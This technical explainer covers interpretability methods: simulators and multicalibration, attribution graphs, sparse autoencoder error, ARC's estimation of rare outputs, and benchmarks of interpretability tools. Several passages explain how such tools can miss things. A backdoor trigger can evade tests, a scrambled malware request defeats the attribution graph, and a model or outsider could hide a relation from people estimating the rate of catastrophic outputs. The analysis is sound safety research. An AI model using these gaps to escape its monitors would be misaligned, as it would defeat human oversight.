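The theorem holds because a simulator's accuracy can't keep improving. Suppose a test of size $s^c$ detects an error in a simulator of size $s$. Adding the test to the simulator makes it larger and lowers its squared error by at least $\varepsilon^2$. This can happen only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, so at some size $s$, no test of size $s^c$ can detect an error. The theorem doesn't identify that size in advance, and the upper limit is enormous. For $c=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Dwork and Tankala give the interval from $n$ to $n^{10^{300}}$.

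For interpretability, the result means that an unexplained function may have a stand-in that passes far more powerful tests, which would help someone who wants to predict the model's outputs. But it also means that a stand-in can pass very strong tests without resembling the function it replaces.

### Where the unpredictable messages are

If a simulator returns 0.9 for a set of messages, it could mean that every message is slightly uncertain, or that most are certain and a few are completely unpredictable. Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma, a 1995 result in complexity theory, implies that the second interpretation is always available. In the lemma's sharpest form, if every simple program gets a yes-or-no function wrong on at least a share $\delta$ of inputs, then there is a set containing at least $2\delta$ of all inputs on which slightly simpler programs do hardly better than guessing. For example,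 if every simple stand-in for `urgent` is wrong on at least 2% of mail, there is a set containing at least 4% of the mail on which slightly simpler stand-ins do hardly better than a coin toss.

Casacuberta and colleagues use multicalibration to prove a more detailed version that needs no assumption about how hard the function is. They divide the inputs into a small number of pieces, and on each piece a constant prediction passes the tests. If the rarer answer makes up a share $b$ of a piece, the piece contains a hardcore set that makes up about $2b$ of it. For example, on messages where the simulator returns 0.9, the rarer answer has a share of 10%, so about four fifths of the messages are practically certain to get a 1 and the other fifth are as unpredictable as coin tosses.

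The researcher can't pick out that fifth with any test in her collection. If she could, the procedure would have found an average of 0.5 where the simulator predicts 0.9 and corrected the simulator. She would learn how much of the mail is beyond her tests, but to identify those messages, she would need stronger tests or access to the network's workings.

### Whether trained networks are already calibrated

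All these predictors come from a procedure that searches for failed tests. Developers instead train neural networks by minimising a loss, so it matters whether that also produces multicalibration. Minimising a loss doesn't guarantee multicalibration for simple models. The best logistic regression, for example, may not even be calibrated overall.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that, in an idealised sense, minimising loss nearly always makes neural networks multicalibrated. The groups here are those that a network with $r$ nodes can pick out. For all but at most $(r+2)/\alpha$ sizes $n$, every network with $n$ nodes whose expected squared loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for that size is multicalibrated, with an error of at most $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$.

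The proof again depends on how often accuracy can improve. If a network fails a test with an error of $\gamma$, attaching the test as a correction requires about $r$ extra nodes and lowers the loss by at least $\gamma^2$. So a near-optimal network can fail badly only if the best possible loss drops sharply when the network grows from $n$ to about $n+r$ nodes. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, there can't be many such drops.

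For groups that a 1,000-node network can identify, an error of 0.1 is possible with $\alpha$ just under 0.01 and a tiny $\varepsilon$. This rules out about 100,000 sizes, so a size chosen at random below a billion would have about a one in 10,000 chance of being ruled out. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises that chance to about one in 100 and requires training to come within 0.0001 of the best possible loss. Błasiok and colleagues also show that adding a small penalty for size to the loss avoids the ruled-out sizes.

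The theorem assumes that training finds a network whose loss on the whole population is close to the lowest possible for a network of its size. It doesn't establish whether gradient descent can find such a network or how much data it would need, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as a promise that fairness requires no extra effort. The theorem covers squared loss and other losses whose expected value is lowest when the network predicts the true probabilities, including the cross-entropy loss common in language-model training.

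*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a related argument to explain why a language model's confidence can match how often its answers are right, even though training rewards only next-token prediction. The paper first groups all strings that express the same answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It then proves that confidence in these grouped answers is calibrated if and only if no small change from a certain family would lower the model's loss. The theorem by Błasiok and colleagues partly supports expecting trained models to meet this condition.

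The paper acknowledges a weak point in the argument. The model must be near the optimum on each kind of question on which someone measures calibration, such as trivia or school mathematics, and not just on the training data as a whole. The paper assumes this rather than proving it. The model must also be able to make the changes through its next-token probabilities, although the theory defines the changes over whole answers.

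Neither result implies much about unexplained functions inside a network. The loss depends on the output, which in the mail model is the flag. Training compares the flag with the correct decision, but never compares $u$ with anyone's judgement of urgency. The flags could be perfectly calibrated even if $u$ were wrong on some group of messages, because another part of the network could compensate.

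### Rare messages, missing tests and other mechanisms

Every guarantee in this theory is an average over one distribution of inputs. Suppose Portuguese-speaking clients send 0.5% of the mail and $\varepsilon=0.01$. A simulator could be wrong about all their messages and change the acceptance rate of any test by at most 0.005, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so the tests wouldn't detect the errors. They would also miss the backdoor in `from_client` if no ordinary message contained the secret phrase.

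The guarantee also covers only the tests in the collection. In theory the collection can include every circuit of size $s$, but step 2 of the construction then requires searching all of them. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that learning a simulator from examples can be computationally hard even when the function is easy to compute. In practice the researcher would search a much smaller collection, or use a learning algorithm that sometimes misses a successful test. If her search finds no successful test, one may still exist.

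The researcher is limited further if she has only random examples. Dwork and Tankala characterise the properties of a yes-or-no function that a small circuit can test from a fixed number of random labelled examples. Up to a small tolerance, they are the properties that depend only on the function's average value on each part of an easily computed partition of the inputs. The researcher can therefore use a few hundred random messages to estimate how often `urgent` returns 1 on long messages or on messages with "today", but she can't use them to test a property that depends on how the outputs are arranged within those categories. She can also write her own messages and rerun the network with one word changed, much as the medical board can with oracle access to the program.

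Even if the simulator passed every test, it would not necessarily explain how the network works. Its parts are the tests that happened to succeed while it was being built, and the definitions don't require them to correspond to components of the network. For example, the same simulator would fit both of the earlier layouts for XOR. Dwork and colleagues conclude similarly that, in science, their method can produce an incorrect model of nature that no efficient inspection would expose.

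The researcher could narrow this gap by treating interventions as part of the input. Each case would then pair a message with an instruction such as "replace this activation with its value on that message", and the simulator would have to reproduce the functions' outputs after the replacement. The same theorems would apply, because they place no restriction on what a case is. Their guarantee would hold only on average over the interventions she included, and the simulator could still fail to predict the effects of the kinds of edits she left out.

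## How much of a real model is left unexplained

The small-circuit model assumes that everything in the network passes through a top-level circuit that someone understands. No tool for large language models meets this assumption, so designers need a way to handle what their tools leave unexplained. The most developed example is Anthropic's attribution graph, which shows the unexplained part within the explanation itself. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

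### Building an attribution graph

The method uses a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. If $z_k$ lists the feature strengths in layer $k$, the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

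$$\hat m_\ell=\sum_{k\le \ell} W_{k\to\ell}\,z_k .$$

The researchers then proceed as follows:

1. They train the transcoder to predict the MLP outputs with few active features. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.
2. They substitute its predictions for the real MLP outputs, which gives the replacement model. The attention heads work as before.
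3. They run the original model on one prompt and freeze its attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text reads from each earlier one. They also freeze the divisors in the model's rescaling steps.
4. They add the transcoder's error on that prompt, $e_\ell=m_\ell-\hat m_\ell$, back in as a constant. The result is the local replacement model.
5. They draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the likely next tokens. Because of the freezing, one feature affects another linearly, and the weight of an edge is the strength of the earlier feature times a fixed number.
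6. They prune the graph to the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and group related features by hand.
7. They suppress or amplify some of these groups in the original model, to check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

In one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" through features for Texas, and a direct path between the two. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

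The local replacement model always reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because the error terms add back whatever the transcoder missed. A stricter test runs the replacement model from step 2, without error terms or freezing. With a 10-million-feature transcoder, the replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't raise the figure.

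The graph also differs from a small top-level circuit in a way that no score measures. In the mail model, the same AND combines the two functions on every message. In the local replacement model, the output on a prompt $x$ is

$$f(x)=C_x\big(z(x),\,e(x)\big),$$

where the circuit $C_x$ itself depends on the prompt through the frozen attention patterns. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes in describing the method, the error terms are also unique to the given input. To obtain $C_x$ and $e(x)$ for a new prompt, someone has to run the original model on it. An attribution graph can therefore explain an output that the model has already produced, but it can't replace the model in predicting the next one.

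### The completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure the unexplained part of a model by how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, then scale the weights of each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its scaled edge weights.

Suppose that the flag in the mail model gets 70% of its input from a feature for urgent wording, 20% directly from the words of the message and 10% from an error node. The feature gets 60% of its own input from the words and 40% from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced all the way back to the words:

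$$0.2+0.7\times0.6=0.62 .$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from an error node, averaged over the nodes in proportion to their influence on the output:

$$\frac{1\times0.9+0.7\times0.6}{1+0.7}\approx0.78 .$$

The replacement score is lower than completeness because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets a share $c$ of its input from sources other than errors, and every path has $d$ steps, completeness is $c$ and replacement is $c^d$. On one prompt, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. With these path lengths, the formula gives replacement scores of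 about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured ones.

Most of the cross-layer design's advantage seems to come from shorter paths, which may not match the model's own. Given a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged these steps, which hid the interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also happens in the original model, the graph with the better score misdescribes it.

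Pruning lowers the scores further, because the discarded nodes then count as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55, the number kept at the default setting. The pruned graph therefore shows less of the computation than the unpruned score suggests.

A replacement score measures shares of influence on a single prompt, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that the explanation is right 61% of the time. If the error nodes carry 39% of the influence on every prompt, they could change the answer on all prompts or on none. The score also differs from the bypass share $\beta$ in the small-circuit model, which is a share of inputs.

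### How often the graphs gave insight

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement of a tool they built, and they say the success rate is hard to quantify. They chose their published examples from the successful cases, and they write that even in those they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

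Some failures come from freezing attention. When Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, it correctly answered "(B)", and the graph traced this answer to a feature active on the token after "(b)". The graph left out how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that computation determined the attention patterns, which were frozen.

In other cases the error nodes hide the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They suspect the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text. Such failures are a problem for safety work because people who attack models often write unusual prompts.

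Even without large errors, the replacement model may compute the same activations through a different mechanism. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects measured in the original model. They also disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. Successful interventions on direct connections are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method of intervention nearly guarantees them. Interventions that test effects reaching the output through several steps are more informative.

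### Newer transcoders and attention

A better transcoder still left a large part of the model unexplained. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Their method activates the 360 strongest features across all layers, instead of ten in each layer. It had a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617, which by the formula above corresponds to paths of between four and five steps. The replacement score is almost the same as the one from 2025, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't measure progress.

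The unexplained share also varies widely between layers. The new method left 27.1% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained on average, compared with 27.6% when every layer had the same number of features. With equal numbers, the unexplained share was under 4% in the last layer but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, where the new method lowered it by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues found that features in middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label. Claims about these features therefore deserve more doubt than the average error suggests.

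A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from the model's own neurons. If the graph includes all of them, the replacement score is 1, because nothing has to be reconstructed and so there is no error. The unexplained part is then in the neurons themselves, which are often polysemantic and which a person still has to interpret. With 10 to 100 active units, the range people can practically study, one published family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons and another did not.

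Researchers have also begun to explain the attention patterns that the original method froze. *Complete replacement models*, from a group called OpenMOSS, add interpretable attention units to the graph. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, offers such graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Another approach changes the model itself so that its attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. Accounting for 90% of the attributed effect then required 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads. The explanation describes the retrained model, so it helps only developers willing to deploy that model.

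### Whether autoencoder error is noise

The error that sparse autoencoders leave is partly systematic, so ignoring it could do more harm than ignoring random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) reports that a linear function of the original activations $h$ could predict about half of the error vector, $h-D(z)$, and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same passages of text as smaller ones. Noise independent of the input would show neither pattern.

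The half of the remainder that Engels and colleagues couldn't predict linearly seemed to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary might still learn, and autoencoders trained on it did worse. When they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions got worse, and the unpredictable half caused a proportional share of the damage. A larger dictionary may therefore recover some of the remainder, but there is little reason to expect it to recover all of it.

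Researchers have also measured how much the reconstruction error affects the model's output. Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing GPT-2's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities two to four and a half times as much as a random change of the same size, which suggested that autoencoders miss something especially important. When Lee and Heimersheim compared the error with more realistic random changes, it no longer stood out. Together, these results suggest that the error does affect the output, but about as much as one would expect from a change of that size.

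Circuits built from learned features also depend on error nodes, which represent the part of the model's activations that those features don't capture. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model. The errors may carry computation that the circuit needs, or removing them may produce activations so unusual that later layers stop working properly. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could replace each error with the error from a similar prompt, which keeps its typical size but removes what is specific to the input.

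Steering experiments also hint at unexplained computation. To change Haiku's output, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. If some of the signal for "Texas" is in an error node, suppressing the Texas features leaves that part in place.

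### Components for rare cases

A circuit can also leave out a component because none of the test inputs depended on it. Suppose a component in the mail model matters on one message in a thousand. Removing it changes the model's average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a search that allows a 1% loss will discard it. A sample of 100 messages has only about a 10% chance of including one on which it matters. The search would find a small, faithful circuit, but the discarded component would still be working in the deployed model.

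Haiku has a mechanism of this kind. Its "can't answer" features make it more likely to decline to guess, and features for familiar names suppress those features. The "can't answer" features are inactive on a question about Michael Jordan, so an ordinary attribution graph omits them, but they are active and affect the answer on a question about the invented "Michael Batkin". The researchers found the mechanism by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. Someone who studied only famous athletes could have given a quite accurate account of how the model recalls facts without ever learning when it declines to answer.

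Error nodes don't reveal this kind of omission. The transcoder may reconstruct the Michael Jordan prompt perfectly, with a replacement score of 1, because the missing features contribute nothing on that prompt. A score for one prompt measures how much of the model's computation on that prompt the graph explains, and excludes anything the model would do only on other prompts.

### Bounding the remainder with a proof

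One can assume that the unexplained part of a model always harms performance as much as it possibly could, instead of measuring its effect on chosen inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small one-layer, attention-only transformers to output the largest number in a short sequence. The networks learned to attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. The researchers used this explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

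The proof divides the margin by which the right answer beats a wrong one into an explained part $L(x)$ and a remainder $r(x)$. If the weights of the network guarantee that $|r(x)|\le b$, then the network is right whenever

$$L(x)>b$$

for every wrong answer. The proof counts all other inputs as failures, even if the network gets them right. If $L(x)$ exceeds $b$ on 90% of inputs, the proven accuracy is 90%, and the real accuracy could be anything from there to 100%.

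The simplest proof of a model's accuracy tries every input and needs no explanation of how the model works. With 64 possible numbers and sequences of four, there are $64^4$ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all and find the exact accuracy. This becomes impossible for longer sequences, because each extra position multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof uses the structure of the weights to handle many inputs at once, but gives a looser bound. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. An explanation can therefore be tested without choosing an ablation, by checking whether it makes the proof shorter without making the bound much worse.

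The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated. Suppose the unexplained part is a sum of 100 terms, each either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and shift the margin by 10. If their signs are independent, the typical shift is only $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$. When the explained part favours the right answer by 3, the proof fails because it must allow for the worst case, even though independent terms would overturn the answer only about once in a thousand times. A large language model has far more such terms and many more layers where they can accumulate.

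### Assuming that unexplained parts are independent

The square-root estimate is much more useful than the worst case, but it rests on an unproven assumption. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, wants to make this kind of reasoning precise. In its heuristic arguments, quantities count as independent until someone points out a relation between them. The researcher Mark Xu discussed the idea on the podcast AXRP (2023), whose host described a heuristic argument as essentially a way of formalising what a mechanism is.

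Suppose that `urgent` returns 1 on 20% of the firm's mail and `from_client` on 30%. The share of mail that the model flags is the average of the product $uc$:

$$\mathbb{E}[uc]=\mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[c]+\mathrm{Cov}(u,c).$$

By default, the researcher sets the covariance to zero and estimates that the model flags $0.2\times0.3=6\%$ of messages. She then notices that `urgent` returns 1 on 40% of the messages where `from_client` does too, so the covariance is 0.06 and her estimate rises to 12%. In this framework, an explanation is a list of the relations that matter, and the default applies to everything else.

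Assuming independence by default misleads when there is a relation that nobody has noticed. Around one million, roughly one number in 14 is prime. If consecutive numbers were independent, both would be prime in about one pair in 190. No pair in this range is, because one of the two numbers is always even. The estimate stays wrong until someone notices this one fact, which is enough to correct it.

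An adversary can make the error much larger. Suppose someone alters both functions to return 1 on any message containing a secret phrase, which appears in one message in a million. A researcher who knows how often each alteration takes effect, but not that they share a trigger, would expect both to take effect on one message in a trillion. The true rate is a million times higher. The separate simulators for `urgent` and `from_client` also failed because they ignored a relation, though no adversary was involved.

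### ARC's results against sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its research around the more concrete goal of estimating properties of a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling does with the same computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this matters for safety. A developer would like to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is low enough. If the true rate is one in a million, a test on 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of finding no catastrophes. Estimating the rate to within 10% would take about 100 million inputs.

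ARC's hope is that knowledge of the weights can replace most of these runs. For a simple case, take a neuron that returns $\max(0,x)$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its average output is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.4\,\sigma ,$$

so nobody needs to sample it. ARC's algorithms carry averages, variances and more complicated measures of dependence from one layer to the next, and use them to estimate the network's average output.

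The approach works on random networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, random weights and normally distributed inputs. The best algorithms beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. Their advantage was larger still for rare outputs. Sampling is nearly useless when an output's probability is well below one divided by the number of samples.

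The default of independence suits random weights, because training has not created relations between the neurons. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on random instances of any architecture, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the matching sampling principle. For trained networks, the estimator would need something more, such as a compact description of the structure that training has added. ARC writes that handling trained networks is "clearly essential" for practical use and is still working on it. The earlier research described in *Low probability estimation* tested trained language models. Methods that analysed the models' internals beat naive sampling, but sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still.

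### What each treatment supports on new inputs

The firm's question about how much mail the model will flag shows how far the three treatments can differ. Suppose the researcher knows how often each function returns 1, and that both return 1 on 60 of 500 randomly chosen messages.

| Treatment of the unknown relation | Share of mail flagged | Where the answer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Measure it | 12%, give or take 3 points | New mail of the same kind |
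| Bound it | Between 0 and 20% | All mail on which the functions return 1 at these rates |
| Assume independence | 6% | Mail on which the functions are also unrelated |

Measurement gives the best answer for next week's mail if next week resembles this one. The bound holds for any other mail with the same two rates, even if an attacker chooses the messages, but a range from 0 to 20% is little help to a firm deciding how many clerks to employ. The default gives a usable figure before anyone has collected a sample, but in this case the figure is half the true one, and she couldn't have detected the error from the calculation.

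A sample of 500 messages contains almost no information about a rare failure, such as one with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. A proof would establish how likely the failure is, but existing proofs cover only very small networks. ARC's methods could in principle give an estimate where sampling and proof can't, but the estimate would be only as good as the list of relations it is based on. Developers shouldn't treat it as a guarantee, especially if the model or an outsider could have hidden a relation from the people making the list.

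Attribution graphs are a form of measurement, but each one covers a single prompt. A graph for the Dallas prompt doesn't support a general claim about geography questions, and Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as evidence that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. The scores can still help with new inputs if the developer recomputes them for each one. On the scrambled request for malware, the large number of error nodes was a sign that the explanation had failed. A monitor could send such prompts to a person, but it would have to build a graph for every prompt it checks. It would also miss prompts that the transcoder reconstructs well but whose features have the wrong labels.

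## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Mislabelled features in a monitor are hard to detect because nobody has a list of the right labels. The researcher with the mail model has the same problem. She can check whether her explanation is faithful, whether a rival explanation passes the same tests and whether a second analysis agrees with the first, but she can't look up the answer. If the firm instead gave her a network that someone had built to compute "urgent and from a client" through known connections, she could run her tool on it and count how many of those connections the tool found.

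Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC. The tool gives every connection a score, and the AUROC is the probability that a random connection in the true circuit scores higher than a random connection outside it. A perfect tool gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0.5. A faithfulness score can be high for a wrong circuit that happens to reproduce the output. The AUROC avoids this problem because it compares the tool's scores with the true circuit.

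### Compiling a program into a transformer

The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to write it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs, written in a language called RASP, into the weights of a transformer. RASP's operations correspond to a transformer's parts. Some change the value at each position in a text, as an MLP does, and others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

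Tracr converts each operation in a program into an MLP or attention head from a hand-written library. It arranges these components in layers so that each step comes after the steps it depends on, and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. The program that Miller and colleagues tested, which computes the proportion of x's so far, uses a residual stream of 14 numbers, 12 of which encode the input. An MLP writes a 1 into the thirteenth number wherever the character is an x, and an attention head averages those values and writes the result into the fourteenth.

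Because this network isn't trained, it looks very different from an ordinary one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction. A tool could do well on it just by keeping everything that isn't zero, but that method would be useless on a trained model. Lindner and colleagues also trained a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, so that variables have to share directions. This makes the network somewhat more realistic, but components that were entirely zero stay zero.

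### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) kept the known programs but trained the weights by gradient descent. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new transformer and left other components unassigned. During training, they made the same interchange interventions on the program and the network, and penalised the network whenever their outputs differed.

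This penalty alone leaves a loophole. Suppose that the network should output $3x+2$ and the assigned component computes it correctly, while two spare components add $x$ and $-x$. The additions cancel, so the network passes. But replacing either spare component with its value on another input would change the output, so a good tool would report both, and the answer key would count them as mistakes. Gupta and colleagues close the loophole with a third term in the training loss:

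$$L = L_{\text{output}} + L_{\text{assigned}} + w\,L_{\text{spare}} .$$

The last term penalises any change in the output when they swap the value of a spare component. They set $w$ between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task, and trained their 16 main models until every swap in the validation data had the intended effect.

The full InterpBench collection contains 86 models, one of which follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Tests on the 16 main models compared two well-known methods. ACDC intervenes on connections to decide which ones to keep, and subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. The two methods had done about equally well in an earlier comparison that used circuits people found by hand as the answer key, but ACDC was clearly better on InterpBench. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about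 74% of the time.

Even here, the correct answer depends on the kind of ablation, as it did for Miller and colleagues' compiled network. Replacing spare components with zeros has an effect, but replacing them with their averages does not.

### Synthetic activations with known features

For sparse autoencoders, researchers can skip the network and generate activations from features they have chosen:

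$$x=\sum_i a_i f_i ,$$

where each $f_i$ is a random direction and only a few of the strengths $a_i$ are above zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had every advantage, since their dictionaries were exactly the right size and their target number of active features was correct. Three common designs explained between 67% and 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth design, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings tested, so the task was at least sometimes possible.

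This is strong evidence against judging an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a more direct measure for synthetic data. It matches the autoencoder's directions $w_j$ one to one with the true directions $d_i$ and averages how well the pairs align:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{matched}}\big|w_j\cdot d_i\big| ,$$

where $L$ and $N$ are the numbers of learned and true features. The standard data set has 16,384 features, some of which form hierarchies, as "dog" and "animal" might. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it to check whether popular quality scores rise when an autoencoder gets closer to the truth.

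Even when an autoencoder has the right directions, its estimates of how strongly each one is active can be wrong. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) held a dictionary fixed and recalculated the strengths separately for each sample, instead of using the encoder's single pass. The recalculated strengths were closer to the true ones, so some of the error comes from the encoder and a better dictionary wouldn't remove it.

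Synthetic features are random directions that mostly switch on independently, which the features of a language model may not do. There is also a little evidence from a network trained on the board game Othello, where researchers know the state of the board at every move. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites a report in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features describing the board.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

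*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is the broadest comparison of tools so far. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks include the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The circuit track also has a fifth model, trained to follow a known indirect-object circuit, which is the only one of the five whose correct connections are known.

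For the other four models, Mueller and colleagues fall back on faithfulness. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes. If $f(C_k)$ is the normalised faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the model's connections, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, even when they outperform the model. One method reached a CPR of 3.20 on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2. The circuit-model distance (CMD), where lower is better, penalises circuits for scoring either above or below the model, so it is the better measure of how well a circuit explains the model.

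CMD gives little weight to small circuits, although these are the ones people can understand. A method would score 0.014, close to the best results in the table, if its circuits were useless with up to 1% of the connections and perfect with 2% or more. Random circuits score much worse, at about 0.75, because even a random half of the network restores almost nothing.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | Indirect object, GPT-2 (CMD) | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Indirect object, Llama (CMD) | Hard science, Llama (CMD) |
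|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Gradient estimate, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Gradient estimate, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Gradient estimate, optimised constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Several gradient steps, along inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
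| Several gradient steps, along activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Gradient estimate for whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Several steps, whole components | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Similarity between outputs and inputs | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

The gradient estimates are versions of attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues judge the version that takes several steps along the inputs to be the best overall on CMD and CPR, but on the known circuit it did no better than the single-step version.

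Entrants to a 2025 competition improved on some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of four methods raised the CPR on GPT-2's indirect-object task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the several-step method along inputs. Another team kept only connections whose effect had a consistent sign across resampled data, and chose among them with an exact optimiser. This lowered CMD slightly on the indirect-object task, but raised it on colour questions in Llama to 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the older method. None of the entries has a published score on the known circuit, so it is unclear whether any finds more of the right connections.

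### Locating a variable

In the second track, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm, and the tool has to find where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. In $17+25$, for example, the algorithm carries a 1. Replacing that digit with its value from $30+47$, which is 0, changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. The researcher then makes the same swap in the model by replacing the features the tool found with their values from $30+47$. The swap works if the model also answers 32. The table shows the percentage of swaps that worked, averaged over layers.

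| Variable and model | Supervised directions | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colour questions, Gemma-2 | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the answer, science questions, Gemma-2 | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Continent of a city, Llama | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
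| Carried one, Llama | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
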